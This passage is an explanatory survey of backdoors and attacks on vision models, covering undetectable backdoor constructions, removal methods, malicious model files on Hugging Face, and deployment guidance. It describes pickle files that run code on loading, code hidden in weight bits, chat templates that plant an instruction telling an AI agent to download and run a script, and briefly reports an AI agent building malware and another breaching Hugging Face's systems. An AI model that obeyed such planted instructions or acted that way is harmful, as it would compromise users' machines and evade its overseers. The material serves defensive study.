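The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple model whose first layer consists of random numbers and in which only the last layer is trained. The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution that differs slightly from the usual one and contains a secret direction. Telling the two distributions apart means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers believe no such algorithm exists. Goldwasser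 and colleagues give a similar construction for small networks with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption from statistics.

The second construction relies on lattices in general, so an attack that worked only on lattices with extra algebraic structure would not by itself undermine it. An efficient quantum algorithm for general lattices would remove the main reason to believe this kind of backdoor is undetectable. The first construction would survive such an algorithm, because cryptographers can build signatures without lattices.

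Practical scanners can still be useful despite these proofs. The first construction works only if every bit of the signature reaches the model correctly, which is almost impossible through a camera. The second covers shallow models with random layers, and nobody has proved the same for a deep object detector trained in the usual way. TrojAI's results also show that scanners can find many backdoors planted by ordinary poisoning, so scanning at least forces an attacker to use more difficult methods. A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser as evidence that removal could be practical where perfect detection isn't, and TrojAI turned to removal in its final year.

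### Three ways to remove a backdoor

The simplest method is to try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data. This often fails, as the INFUSE tests showed. A more drastic version called SEAM first trains the model on random labels to erase both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its proper task, then retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled images.

To prune a network, the defender runs clean images through it and removes the units that barely activate, on the theory that some of them respond mainly to the trigger. Fine-tuning then recovers the ordinary accuracy lost in pruning. The method works less well if the attacker has placed the backdoor in units that the model also needs for clean images.

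Unlearning retrains the model to stop responding to the backdoor trigger. If trigger inversion has recovered a pattern, the defender can add it to clean images and train the model on them with the correct labels. Without a recovered trigger, the defender can search for small image changes that cause mistakes and train on the changed images instead. This is the same procedure as adversarial training, but here the defender hopes the search will find the backdoor, since activating it is one of the easiest ways to make a backdoored model fail.

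All three methods depend on the clean images. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested seven removal methods against seven attacks on image classifiers, using several kinds of clean data. Images from the model's own training set preserved accuracy best but sometimes left the backdoor working. Generated images, or photographs from another source, could push the weights farther from the attacker's values. This removed some backdoors more thoroughly but also reduced ordinary accuracy, and the effect varied by attack. The robot company would be using its own street photographs, which probably differ from the supplier's training data, so it should expect some loss of accuracy and can't count on removing the backdoor more thoroughly.

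TrojAI scored removal with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

For clean models the first factor counts as 1, so a method that did nothing would score about 0.5 if half the models were clean. In the image-classification round, a simple pruning method scored 0.52. It reduced the attack's success to 24 per cent, but it also cut accuracy on the clean models to 51 per cent.

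A method from the research institute SRI International did much better, with an attack success rate of 7 per cent and accuracy of at least 96 per cent. (Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, and 0.94 fits the other figures better.) The method leaves the backdoor in the weights and adds a second network, which the robot would have to run all the time. This network compares the model's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images and corrects anything that looks wrong. SRI had trained it on 288 other traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and few companies have such a collection.

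### Repairing an object detector

Removal methods designed for classifiers work poorly on object detectors. The team behind BadDet+ has since tried to remove its own attack and the older BadDet. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, gave the defender a backdoored detector and a small set of clean images, 500 of everyday objects or 100 of traffic signs. They tried four standard methods based on fine-tuning and pruning. With the best of these, the trigger still worked 94.5 per cent of the time on everyday objects and 65.3 per cent of the time on traffic signs. (These and the following figures are medians over three detector designs and several attacks.)

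Dunnett and colleagues identify two reasons why unlearning doesn't transfer easily from classifiers to object detectors. A backdoored classifier can only give a wrong label, but a backdoored detector may also miss the object, and the defender doesn't know which failure to look for. The detector's training loss also adds up errors over many boxes, most of which have nothing to do with the trigger, and this weakens the signal that should remove the backdoor.

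Their method picks one object and searches for a small change inside its box. The search can either raise a false class above the detection threshold or push every class below it, and it tends towards whichever is easier for that model. Training then raises the score of the true class and lowers the scores of competing classes, using only the boxes that belong to the chosen object. This reduced the trigger's success to 16.3 per cent on everyday objects and 3.7 per cent on traffic signs. It also lowered the ratio of the detector's accuracy after the repair to its original accuracy by up to 0.10. With only a quarter of the clean images (25 for traffic signs), the trigger worked 10.8 per cent of the time, still far less than with any of the standard methods.

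The 3.7 per cent combines two very different results. After the repair, triggers that change a traffic sign's class worked only 1.4 per cent of the time, but triggers that hide the sign still worked 25.1 per cent of the time. The part of the training that restores the true class and lowers its rivals increased the success rate of hiding triggers, which was 13.8 per cent without it. A one-in-four chance of missing a stop sign that carries a trigger is still serious for a robot that needs to know whether drivers face one. The method also doesn't deal with triggers that create false objects.

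Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is still unsolved. If a buyer repaired every downloaded model as a precaution and only 1 in 1,000 had a backdoor, the other 999 would lose accuracy for no benefit. Researchers can measure how well a repair worked because they planted the trigger themselves, but the robot company doesn't know the trigger, so it can't calculate the attack success rate before or after the repair.

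## Have attackers done any of this outside research?

Researchers created all the backdoors, patches and poisoned datasets described so far. Criminals do attack the public repositories where a company might download a stop-sign detector. In the best-documented cases, though, they wanted control of the computer that opened the model file and did not care what the model could recognise.

### Files that run code when opened

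To share a trained model, its developer has to save it to a file. Many teams use pickle, a tool built into Python that Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* describes as popular and easy to use. A pickle file lists instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, such as creating a table of numbers and attaching it to a layer. Some objects need a function to rebuild them, so an instruction can also call a function by name. An attacker can name a function that starts another program.

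Python executes these instructions as it loads the file, so the attacker's program runs before the model receives an image. If the file also contains an accurate, untampered detector, no test of the model's behaviour would reveal the attack. Backdoor scanners would miss it too, because they examine the weights or the outputs.

Formats that store only numbers close this route, but a model usually comes with other files. Its settings file can point to Python code written by the uploader, which loading software normally runs only if the user allows it. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw that bypassed this safeguard in Transformers, a widely used library for loading models. One altered entry in the settings file made the library fetch and run an attacker's code without a warning. The flaw affected only installations with an optional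 add-on, which is common on machines with graphics processors. Researchers at the security firm Pluto demonstrated the flaw, and Underhill reports no attack that used it.

Attackers can also hide malicious code in the weights themselves. A 32-bit weight has more precision than most models need, so an attacker can overwrite its last few bits with pieces of a program and barely change the model's answers. NCSC-NZ warns that antivirus software may not check there, and notes that compression can break up the hidden program. The delivery-robot company compresses its detector anyway, but only after its engineers have loaded the original file.

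### What attackers have uploaded

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs (2025) reported finding two malicious models on Hugging Face. Loading either one connected the user's computer to an outside address and gave whoever was there remote control. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either file. Both files were damaged, but Python could run the malicious instructions before reaching the damaged part. According to CNCF's *nullifAI*, an incident record from an open-source software foundation, Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of learning about them, and the scanner can now check damaged files. Kowatek's *Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Exploit Novel Attack Technique* adds that the researchers took the damage as a sign that somebody was testing the method. The models may never have harmed anyone.

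In several cases from late 2026, the attackers had a clearer criminal purpose. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported fake copies of the language model Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

On 24 November the security company JFrog found a fake version of another language model, Llama, with files that stole passwords and access keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that an AI agent built it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. That day Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved. JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

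Two days later, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* reports five malicious language models from two attackers. The models were in GGUF, a common format for running language models on a personal computer. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation before it reaches the model.

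One attacker had added a remote-control program to the end of two model files, in a part that loading software never reads. On the day of the scan, the attacker rewrote the templates so that the models would begin each answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the other attacker's template added a false instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

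This second template resembles a backdoor because it does nothing until the trigger appears. But it is text stored beside the weights, so anyone who opens it can read it, and Düzgün's tool can rebuild a clean file without changing the weights. A stop-sign detector has no chat template, although a robot that takes written instructions might.

The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, but the number of victims may be lower, because one person can download a file several times and copies of the first attacker's models from before the rewrite had no command to start the hidden program. *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026) had reported by 29 November that Hugging Face had blocked all five.

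Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the scan covered only malicious templates and hidden programs, so it could not have found a backdoor in a model's weights. Broader scans give much higher numbers that are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models, while JFrog found just over 100 models that could run any code an attacker chose. A suspicious feature can be harmless, and JFrog's methods have since removed 96 per cent of false alarms. The article's conclusion that these repositories are "comprehensively compromised" goes well beyond those figures.

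Some criminals use the repositories only for advertising. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes 3,501 pages on Hugging Face and 1,559 on the code-sharing site GitHub that promoted fake video game cheats. One installer carried a program that steals information from Windows computers, which put people at risk even if they never loaded a model.

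An intruder inside the repository's own systems could be more dangerous than a dishonest uploader. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its production infrastructure (Underhill, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, 2026).

None of the malicious files described here was designed to make a camera miss an object or report a false one, but they could still lead to that. An engineer's computer may hold the training photographs, the finished weights and the keys that sign software updates. An intruder who controls it could poison the dataset or substitute a different model. Either change would come from an employee's machine, and the intruder could use the keys to give it a valid signature.

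### Demonstrations on products in use

Tests on working products are closer to the attacks in this field, but the people who run them intend to expose a weakness rather than cause harm. At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, the researcher Bill Swearingen tested a patterned car wrap against a roadside camera and said it worked, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). His statement is weaker evidence than a published test with counted trials, such as the one on four production cars.

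### An official claim and its sources

Agencies from eight countries, including NCSC-NZ, make a stronger claim in their joint guidance of March 2026. They write that "adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data," but name no victim, dataset or date. They attribute the statement to "joint reporting on AI data security" and add that other research from 2025 found that several organisations had been victims.

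The joint reporting is almost certainly *AI Data Security* (2025), because the guidance refers readers to a publication with that title. The US National Security Agency wrote it with other American agencies and with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. *AI Data Security* describes no incident. It comes closest in stating that "malicious actors employ data poisoning to corrupt the learning process", but that statement is part of an explanation of how such attacks work and doesn't confirm that anyone has carried one out.

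The most concrete evidence in the NSA document comes from 2023 research on how cheaply someone could poison large public datasets, which does not show that anybody has done it. An attacker could often poison a dataset effectively by spending roughly $1,000 on expired web domains that it links to, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a collection of captioned images. Wikipedia publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times, and the research estimated that someone who made false edits just before each copy could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of it.

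The other claim has changed since the guidance first appeared. In the original version, published in October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that around 25 per cent of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. In the March version, the agencies replaced this figure with "several". They may not have lost confidence in it, because they also replaced the percentages in a separate passage about data leaks.

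They don't name the research, but it is probably the survey in *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025). ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, commissioned the survey of 3,001 information security workers in Britain and the United States. For the previous 12 months, 26 per cent reported AI data poisoning and 19 per cent reported ransomware.

That comparison is hard to believe. Ransomware victims know about the attack at once because it locks their files and demands payment, while poisoned data is much harder to notice. If the survey is correct, about 780 respondents worked for organisations that had noticed a poisoning attack within a year, yet Muncaster describes none of these cases. Some respondents may have counted any bad or misleading data as poisoning. The survey is better evidence of security staff's worries than of actual attacks.

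The agencies could also have secret evidence, so their claim may be true even though the public sources don't support it. Even then, we could infer little from it about cars or robots, because "AI training data" includes data for chatbots, spam filters and many other systems, and the guidance doesn't specify which kind the adversaries poisoned.

### Why so few cases are public

Criminals have easier ways to make money from the same access. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library so that installing it also installed cryptocurrency-mining software, according to NCSC-NZ. In 2026, attackers took over PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, for 42 minutes and used it to steal credentials, The Next Web reports.

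A stolen password is valuable to an attacker whatever the victim's model does, but a backdoor in a stop-sign detector is valuable only if someone puts the trigger on a sign and can profit from the result. Someone who only wants a robot to miss a sign can cover the sign with a bag, which works on every detector and requires no knowledge of how any of them work.

Attacks on perception may also be rare because they often fail. An attacker who tried a published sticker design on the four production cars would most likely have achieved nothing. There would have been no accident to investigate and probably no report.

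Successful attacks could be hard to recognise too. A robot that rolls past a stop sign because of a sticker looks much like one whose detector has made an ordinary mistake, and the sticker may be gone before anyone checks. If investigators publicly identify each attack with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance that n attacks leave no public record is

(1 − p)^n

If each attack had a 50 per cent chance of being recorded, five attacks would all go unrecorded about 3 per cent of the time. If the chance were 5 per cent, that figure would be 77 per cent. A lack of reports is therefore good evidence of a lack of attacks only if investigators usually recognise attacks when they happen. For backdoors they probably don't, since scanners miss unfamiliar triggers and their alarms are often false.

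Secrecy further limits the public record. Most of the repository cases became public because security companies and independent researchers scan files that anyone can download and benefit from publishing what they find. They can't scan a detector that a supplier sold privately to a carmaker. A company that found a backdoor in such a model might replace the model without telling anyone, especially if cars using it were already on the road.

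People are likely to try to deceive machine vision in war, but war is one of the hardest settings for outsiders to judge. Armies have long used decoys and camouflage against human observers, and the same measures may fool a trained detector, so a photograph of a dummy tank doesn't show that anyone designed it to fool a model. Proof would require the designers' plans or records from the weapon that was fooled, and armies have good reason to keep both secret.

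Of these explanations, the most directly supported is that attackers have easier options, because they have repeatedly had access to models or training code and used it for something else. That reasoning applies to attackers who want money. A state or saboteur who wants one particular machine to fail might prefer an attack that looks like an ordinary fault. The small number of recorded attacks therefore gives developers some reassurance about common crime, but much less about states or saboteurs.

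## Is weakness to attack the same thing as brittleness?

A delivery robot's detector can miss a stop sign because someone put a sticker on it, or because low sun shines into the camera. The second failure is brittleness, the tendency to fail sharply under changes that a person would handle. If both failures have the same cause, a developer who tests for one also learns about the other, and one remedy might reduce both.

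### Useful patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that models are easy to attack because they learn patterns that are real but fragile. They define a feature as any number computed from an image. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and f is a feature scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if

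average of y × f(x) > 0

and it is also robust if it stays useful after the worst change an attacker can make:

average of the smallest y × f(x + δ) within the attacker's limit > 0

A non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but a small adversarial change to the image can make that feature misleading. One example is the faint texture on stop signs that adversarial training makes a model ignore. Ordinary training teaches a model to use any feature that improves its predictions, whether or not the feature is robust.

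To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took a set of training images and chose a wrong class for each one. They changed each image very slightly, until an ordinary model gave the wrong class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set simply looks mislabelled, with a clear picture of a frog marked "truck". They trained new models on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels:

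| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same wrong class for every image of a kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every frog in the training set has the label "truck", a model that learned from visible shapes would call real frogs trucks and score close to zero. The model in the last row scored 43.7 per cent, so it must have learned from the invisible changes, and the same patterns must occur in ordinary photographs. This also helps explain why attacks transfer between models. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the altered images were also the easiest to fool with attacks made on the original model. If fragile patterns are useful, it makes sense that robust training reduces accuracy.

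In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. But they found attacks that this theory doesn't explain. They attacked one network and showed the altered images to four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If the others' answers change too, the attack has probably altered a feature that every network learns from the data. If they don't, the attack exploits a flaw in the first network's particular weights, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

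When attacks could change each pixel by at most 1/255, 64.3 per cent of the successful ones moved the other networks' answers by less than a tenth of what a real change of class would. With a limit of 8/255, only 0.2 per cent did. Attacks that exploit blind spots are also easy to disrupt. When Crawford and colleagues designed attacks not to transfer, small random rotations, crops and colour changes restored the right label 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for ordinary attacks. A sticker has to work from many positions, usually on a detector whose weights its designer has never seen, so it probably relies mostly on features that networks share.

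Some weaknesses have nothing to do with learning. Striped patterns fooled hand-written stereo algorithms as well as trained ones.

### Shortcuts and natural trojans

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument to failures with no attacker. A shortcut is a rule that works on test images drawn from the same source as the training images but fails elsewhere. One network recognised cows well on grass but poorly on a beach, because grass had been a good predictor of cows. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

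Geirhos and colleagues write that adversarial examples can "at least partly" be seen as a consequence of shortcut learning. Backdoors fit the idea even better, because a yellow square that predicts "speed limit" in poisoned training data is a shortcut someone planted on purpose.

Ordinary data might therefore produce something like a backdoor by accident. The summary of the TrojAI report says that this often happens, and that attackers could exploit these "natural trojans" just like planted triggers. The chapter describing the experiments uses the more cautious term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that somebody intended the weakness.

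The researchers took the clean models that at least half of the competing teams' best scanners had wrongly flagged, and compared their training settings with those of random groups of clean models. In most rounds, the flagged models made up between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models. In several rounds, they had undergone stronger adversarial training than the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such training simply removes fragile features. However, a scanner's false alarm doesn't prove that a model has a weakness an attacker could exploit.

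Reese and colleagues also ran a direct test on models that classify traffic signs. They optimised patches covering 5 to 15 per cent of a sign, to match the triggers that NIST had planted in the backdoored models. Some of the most effective patches were rediscovered triggers. With those excluded, success rates on clean and backdoored models were similar, and no patch worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. Patches of random noise rarely had any effect, so the models were vulnerable to particular patterns and not to having part of the sign covered.

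A third experiment looked for conditions that could act as triggers without any patch. The researchers trained a model to name the type of facility in a satellite image, which it did correctly 67 per cent of the time. For each type, they compared the error rate p among n images taken under one condition with the rate p′ among n′ other images:

z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p* is the error rate for both groups together. A z beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance in a single comparison. For military facilities, images taken between eight and nine in the morning gave a z of −14.3. The researchers searched many time windows and kept the most extreme result, but a value that large would survive a correction for this. It is less clear that the hour itself caused the difference. The method assumes that conditions such as time and location are independent, and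 satellites may well pass over different regions at different times.

These experiments support a weaker claim than the one in the summary. Clean models have weaknesses that resemble triggers, but those found so far were less reliable than planted ones. They could still be useful to an attacker. For example, the researchers imagine an army that builds a football pitch on its base to mislead a model that associates pitches with schools.

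### Resisting attacks and coping with new photographs

If fragile features cause both problems, models trained to resist attacks should also be more accurate on unfamiliar photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Some of the shifts were artificial, such as added noise or adversarial changes. Others were natural, using unmodified photographs from a different collection.

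A more accurate model usually does better on new photographs too, whether or not anyone has made it robust. Taori and colleagues therefore measured what they called effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy expected from the standard test

The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to 78 ordinary models. If models that score 80 per cent on the standard test typically score 68 on the new photographs, one of them that scores 71 has an effective robustness of 3 points.

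The main comparison used ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected using the original ImageNet procedure. Across the models that weren't trained in the ordinary way, the correlation between effective robustness to attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05, or practically zero. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions, such as blur and simulated fog, had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

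There were exceptions. On sets of nearly identical video frames, where the score depended on the worst frame, adversarially trained models did 6.7 points better than expected on one dataset and 4.9 on the other. Neighbouring frames differ only slightly, which is similar to what these models are trained to handle. But the models started from lower accuracy, and on the first dataset, robust versions of one common network still scored 8.5 points lower on the worst frames than the ordinary version. One adversarially trained model also did much better than expected on sculptures, paintings and other renditions of familiar objects.

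These models are now old, and the study doesn't show how newer ones behave. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect mixed results. It analyzes a classifier with two cues, one that always matches the label, like the shape of a bird, and one that usually does, like the water behind it. Suppose the shape separates the classes by 2 units and the background by 3, and the background matches the label in almost every training image. An attack that weakens both cues by 1 unit leaves the shape at 1 and the background at 2, so the background goes from 1.5 times as strong as the shape to twice as strong. Training on the attacked data therefore makes the classifier rely more on the background.

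The effect reverses if the shape is the easier cue. Wang and colleagues also found that when the background matched the label less consistently, the attacks reduced reliance on it in a wide range of cases. They confirmed these patterns in artificial data with simple classifiers, so the patterns explain how robust training could help or harm, but we can't use them to predict which will happen in a stop-sign detector.

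Much larger pretrained models are still brittle. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. They applied nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. The models were generally not robust to these edits, which also reduced accuracy in tasks that used the models' output. Further training improved robustness without making the models less useful, a more encouraging result than adversarial training usually gives.

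More training data alone may do little to protect models from attack. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models and separated the effect of data from that of model size. Ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate only about 0.5 points lower, while ten times as many parameters was associated with a rate 12.5 points lower. Because their tests mixed deliberate masks with natural changes of style, they show a general improvement with size but not whether the models that resist attacks best also cope best with new photographs.

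### Where robust models and people disagree

A detector that relied on the same features as people would presumably fail more predictably. Some earlier research found that adversarially trained models respond to images more like people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues put this to a harder test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026).

In one study, researchers took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. They adjusted the inputs to an image generator until one classifier labelled the picture, for example, a lion and the other a garbage truck. The generator kept the pictures object-like, whereas earlier searches that changed pixels directly often produced images people couldn't recognise. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008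 pictures.

The four models agreed with individual people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The average had to be 50 per cent, because the two models in a pair always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with each person. An individual model could still have scored well above 50 per cent, but none did. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a model with human-like categories would have scored between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent on the same test. People's answers were consistent enough to make this possible, since the majority view of the other participants predicted each person's choice at least 85 per cent of the time.

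A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Among these models, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that those more resistant to attack agreed more with people.

The study didn't include ordinary models, so robust training may still have brought these classifiers closer to human judgement. All the models were trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. Such training controls a model's answers only for images very close to real photographs, and the generated pictures are well outside that range.

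In a smaller study, Zimmerli and colleagues compared models with six people on photographs from ten classes, with coloured geometric masks laid over them. The people stayed above 93 per cent accuracy even under the heaviest masks, where the best models reached about 87 per cent. One of those models was an older network with further training on similar masks, so training on a specific change can close much of the gap for that change.

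### Realistic attackers and worst cases

The limit of 4/255 is mathematically convenient, but few attackers are bound by it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that most papers on defences studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security problem. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign doesn't need a change that people can't see, and can knock the sign over instead. Wind sometimes knocks signs over too, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs even when there is no attacker. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state what a plausible attacker wants and can do before claiming that a defence improves security.

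The objection is strong against invisible changes to every pixel but weaker against stickers and road posters, which people can physically put in place. The lack of recorded attacks on cars also supports the objection. A related criticism is that the usual limit on the size of changes excludes most of what goes wrong in practice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that small, bounded changes can't represent lighting, weather or camera defects, and proposes training against models of that natural variation instead.

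Researchers can justify worst-case tests without assuming an attacker. Average accuracy hides rare failures, and a deliberate search can find them, as the search at Five AI did. Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as a diagnostic tool, because a change to the input that alters the model's answer but not the content suggests that the model has learned a shortcut.

The defence is more convincing if the search covers changes that could really happen. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, keep the adversarial search but replace pixel changes with changes of scene:

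1. Start with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly".
2. Have a language model suggest edits that add another object, change a description or move the scene, and discard captions that read unnaturally.
3. Generate a picture from each remaining caption.
4. Use an object detector to check that the dragonfly is still there.
5. Keep the picture that an older classifier, ResNet-50, gets most wrong, and build the next edit on its caption.

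After three rounds, the dragonfly is perched on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets. Accuracy fell by about 45 per cent in image classification and by about 23 per cent in a similar test where models answered questions about pictures. The pictures were also hard for newer models that weren't used to choose them, so the models share weaknesses in what they recognise as well as in how they respond to pixels.

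The third-round pictures were even harder than ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs chosen because models misclassify them. On the same classes, the tested models averaged 27.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-A and 22.6 per cent on the third-round pictures. Some of this difficulty may come from the generator. A program checked that each object was present, but a picture that passes this check might still confuse a person. Some scenes, such as a dragonfly surrounded by planets, are also ones a robot would rarely encounter. But the same method could place a stop sign behind a branch or against a red shopfront, and a developer would learn something useful from failures on those pictures.

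### Failures without an attacker

Regulators have recently dealt with several cases in which automated vehicles failed to respond properly to things in front of them, with no sign of an attack. In May 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. That October the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop sign extended. Waymo said the car couldn't see the lights or the sign from its position. In December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses.

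NHTSA was also investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, throughout 2025. It had opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. These cases may not all be detector failures. A car can detect a chain and still misjudge whether it can pass, or detect a school bus and apply the wrong rule.

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to NHTSA, draws on earlier failures to argue that neural networks make statistical guesses from patterns and can't reason about unfamiliar situations, so their failures are hard to predict. One of her main examples is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. She also argues that automation replaces some human errors in driving with human errors in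 coding. Her account of neural networks fits the idea of shortcut learning, although a list of failures can't show how often they happen.

Developers reply with crash rates. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at junctions. The distance was too short to compare deaths, since American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

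Both sides can be right, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still fail repeatedly at one kind of obstacle, just as a detector with high accuracy can fail on one kind of sticker. The crash rates are good evidence against the view that brittle perception makes driverless cars unsafe overall. But they apply to Waymo's cars, which combine cameras with lidar and radar, so they don't show that a camera-only system or a pavement robot is equally safe.

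Most of the security tests described so far would probably have missed these failures. A search for tiny pixel changes starts from a clear image and doesn't produce fog or a chain across a road. Backdoor scanners look for a planted trigger, and a patch test covers only the objects testers put patches on. The search method would have been more useful if applied to driving conditions. Testers could have varied the thickness of a barrier, the height of the sun or the density of dust in a simulator, and looked for the combination that caused the worst driving instead of averaging the results over all combinations.

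If Waymo's account is correct, the bus's lights and stop sign in Atlanta were out of the camera's view, so no improvement to the detector could have made them visible. A closed-loop test with the bus at many angles could still have revealed that the car drives on when it can't see whether it has to stop.

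## What must a developer check and show before deployment?

Even after screening its data, attacking its own detector and driving the robot around a course, the delivery-robot company still has to convince someone else, such as a customer, an insurer or a regulator, that the robot is fit for the street. Governments have issued advice and some binding rules, and standards bodies have added voluntary standards. Developers can follow the main documents by adopting a process or keeping a record, and none of them sets a figure for how well a detector must resist attack.

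### What to ask a supplier

The joint guidance on AI supply chains has the most practical advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published the first version, and seven partner agencies, including NCSC-NZ, joined it for the March 2026 revision. The guidance divides the supply chain into five parts and suggests key questions about each. The table below shortens these questions, and its last column gives answers that the robot company could check.

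| Component | Key question | A checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How do you know that nobody has tampered with it? | A record of who took and labelled each photograph |
| Model | How do you know that nobody has modified it, and that the saved file is safe? | The file's hash, and the name of the public model it started from |
| Software | Do the libraries add vulnerabilities? | A list of every library and its version |
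| Infrastructure and hardware | How do you limit the ways in that they offer an attacker? | Signed drivers, and logs of who used the training machines |
| Third-party services | How do you avoid risk from another company's poor security? | A contract with audit rights and a duty to report incidents |

The March revision also added advice on outside data, according to the Australian government's summary of changes. A company should first put this data on an isolated system, scan it there with automated tools, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. For the robot company, isolation mainly protects the engineers' computers from malicious files. The scans are less reliable against poisoned photographs, because the image-manipulation detectors that Liao and colleagues tried caught almost none of the poisoned photographs they had made.

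Another suggestion is to train models on different datasets and compare their answers. The company could train one detector with a vendor's photographs and one without. If the vendor had mislabelled many signs, the two would disagree on ordinary streets. If the vendor had planted a backdoor, they would probably agree until a test image contained the trigger, so this comparison could miss the backdoor, as an accuracy test could.

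The evidence does not fully support some of the guidance's advice. The guidance lists pruning, compression and fine-tuning as ways to reduce some poisoning attacks, though they also reduce performance. But in experiments, some backdoors survived fine-tuning and others started working only after compression. The guidance also suggests that adversarial training can improve a model's overall performance, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A company that uses any of these methods needs to test the model again afterwards.

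### What a hash, a signature and a parts list prove
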